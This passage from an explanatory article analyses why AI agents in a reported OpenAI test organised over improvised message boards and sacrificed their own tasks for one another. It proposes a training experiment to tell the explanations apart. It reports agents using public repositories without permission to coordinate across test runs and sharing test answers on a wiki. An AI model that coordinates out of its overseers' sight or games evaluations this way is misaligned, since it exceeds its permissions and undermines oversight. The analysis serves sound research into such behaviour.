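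When its own turn came, the agent that had first suggested the risky experiment called off its plan minutes before submitting. It estimated that the plan had perhaps a 20% chance of ruining its task and would be useful in fewer than 5% of cases. Wijk and colleagues think the agent was weighing the value of the discovery against the risk to its own task. That would be evidence against simple obedience and would be consistent with group rewards, under which an agent should refuse a risk that outweighs the expected benefit. However, the estimates could also refer only to the agent's own chances of success, in which case a purely self-interested agent would have made the same decision.

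It takes more than one cause to explain all of this. The agents probably gathered mainly because they faced a common obstacle, and a learned tendency to defer to other agents probably explains many of their larger sacrifices. Something in training also seems to have made them willing to help without being told to, but no public evidence shows that it was a group reward. OpenAI trained its Dota 2 agents on partly shared rewards, but it hasn't said whether it used anything similar here.

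### Evidence from other agents

If capability and a common obstacle were enough to make agents organise, capable agents from other developers should organise in similar ways. The evidence is mixed. Anthropic's teams of agents often duplicated or overwrote each other's work, even with a forum and a common task. But Anderson points out that during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories without permission to coordinate across separate test runs. Anderson suspects that Anthropic uses similar subagent training. If so, the incident doesn't show how much of the coordination came from capability and how much from training.

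OpenAI's agents have also done this elsewhere. Techzine's *AI model development needs a security fix, but how?* reports that months earlier, AI agents had used a German wiki to share methods and answers for another test. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, discusses another message board used by OpenAI agents and expects agents to create such channels more often as they become more capable. That may be right, but newer models are usually more capable and have also had more training in working with other agents, so we can't tell from a trend across models which of the two matters.

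The mix of models on the July board doesn't show whether the internal research model's particular training made the difference either. That model accounted for about 95% of the agents, but this share means little without knowing how many agents of each model OpenAI started and how long it let them run. Participation rose with the amount of reasoning an agent could do, and GPT-5.6 Sol had probably also learned to use the collaboration tool, since OpenAI trains its frontier models on it.

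### A training comparison that could decide

A developer could test the explanations by training four versions of one model on the same tasks with the same amount of computing power:

1. One version always works alone.
2. One works alongside other agents and can talk to them, but each agent's reward depends only on its own result.
3. One works as a subagent, and its reward depends on the orchestrator's result.
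4. One works alongside other agents that have tasks of their own, and all of them receive the sum of the scores.

The developer would have to block improvised channels during training, or all four versions might learn to use them, as OpenAI's model did. Each version would then work on harmless tasks with individual scores and an optional forum, much like the three repair agents with their shared repository. Only some groups would face a common obstacle.

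If the version that had always worked alone also organised when it met a common obstacle, multi-agent training would not be needed to explain the July case. If only the other three did, the differences between them would show which kind of training mattered. The version with individual rewards matters because agents might learn to cooperate just by meeting useful partners, without a shared reward or an orchestrator.

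The test should also vary who asks for a sacrifice and how much the sacrifice achieves. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of completing its own task and would have to abandon that task to help others. In one case, abandoning it would raise the chances of 100 other agents by one percentage point each, for an expected gain of one success. In the other, it would raise the chances of only ten agents by the same amount, for an expected gain of 0.1 successes.

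An agent that has learned to maximise the group's total should make the sacrifice in the first case and refuse in the second, whether or not anyone asks. An obedient agent should make the sacrifice in both cases if a coordinator orders it to, and in neither if it only reads about the need on the forum. An agent that maximises only its own score should refuse in both cases unless it expects something in return.

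OpenAI could also test copies of its research model saved at different points in training. If the earliest copies already looked for other agents, despite having had little chance to be rewarded for using improvised channels, the habit probably didn't come mainly from the first message board. Outside researchers can't currently run this test because OpenAI encrypted the model and restricted access to it after the incident.

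How developers should respond depends partly on why the agents organised. OpenAI plans to train models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stop when a task is broken. Training agents to distrust such instructions should help if they were too obedient, but an agent that had learned to maximise a group's score might volunteer without any instruction. Training agents to stop when a task is broken would remove much of their reason to look for help. Anderson would find the incident less worrying if subagent training largely explained it than if agents had learned to form groups as a general strategy for getting results.

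For the July test, OpenAI gave each agent its own task and did not intend the agents to have any contact. By that standard, all of their organisation was emergent. But the model's training had made contact with other agents useful, partly by OpenAI's design. So even if a builder designs no interaction into a deployment, the agents may still interact in ways that a developer designed into their training.
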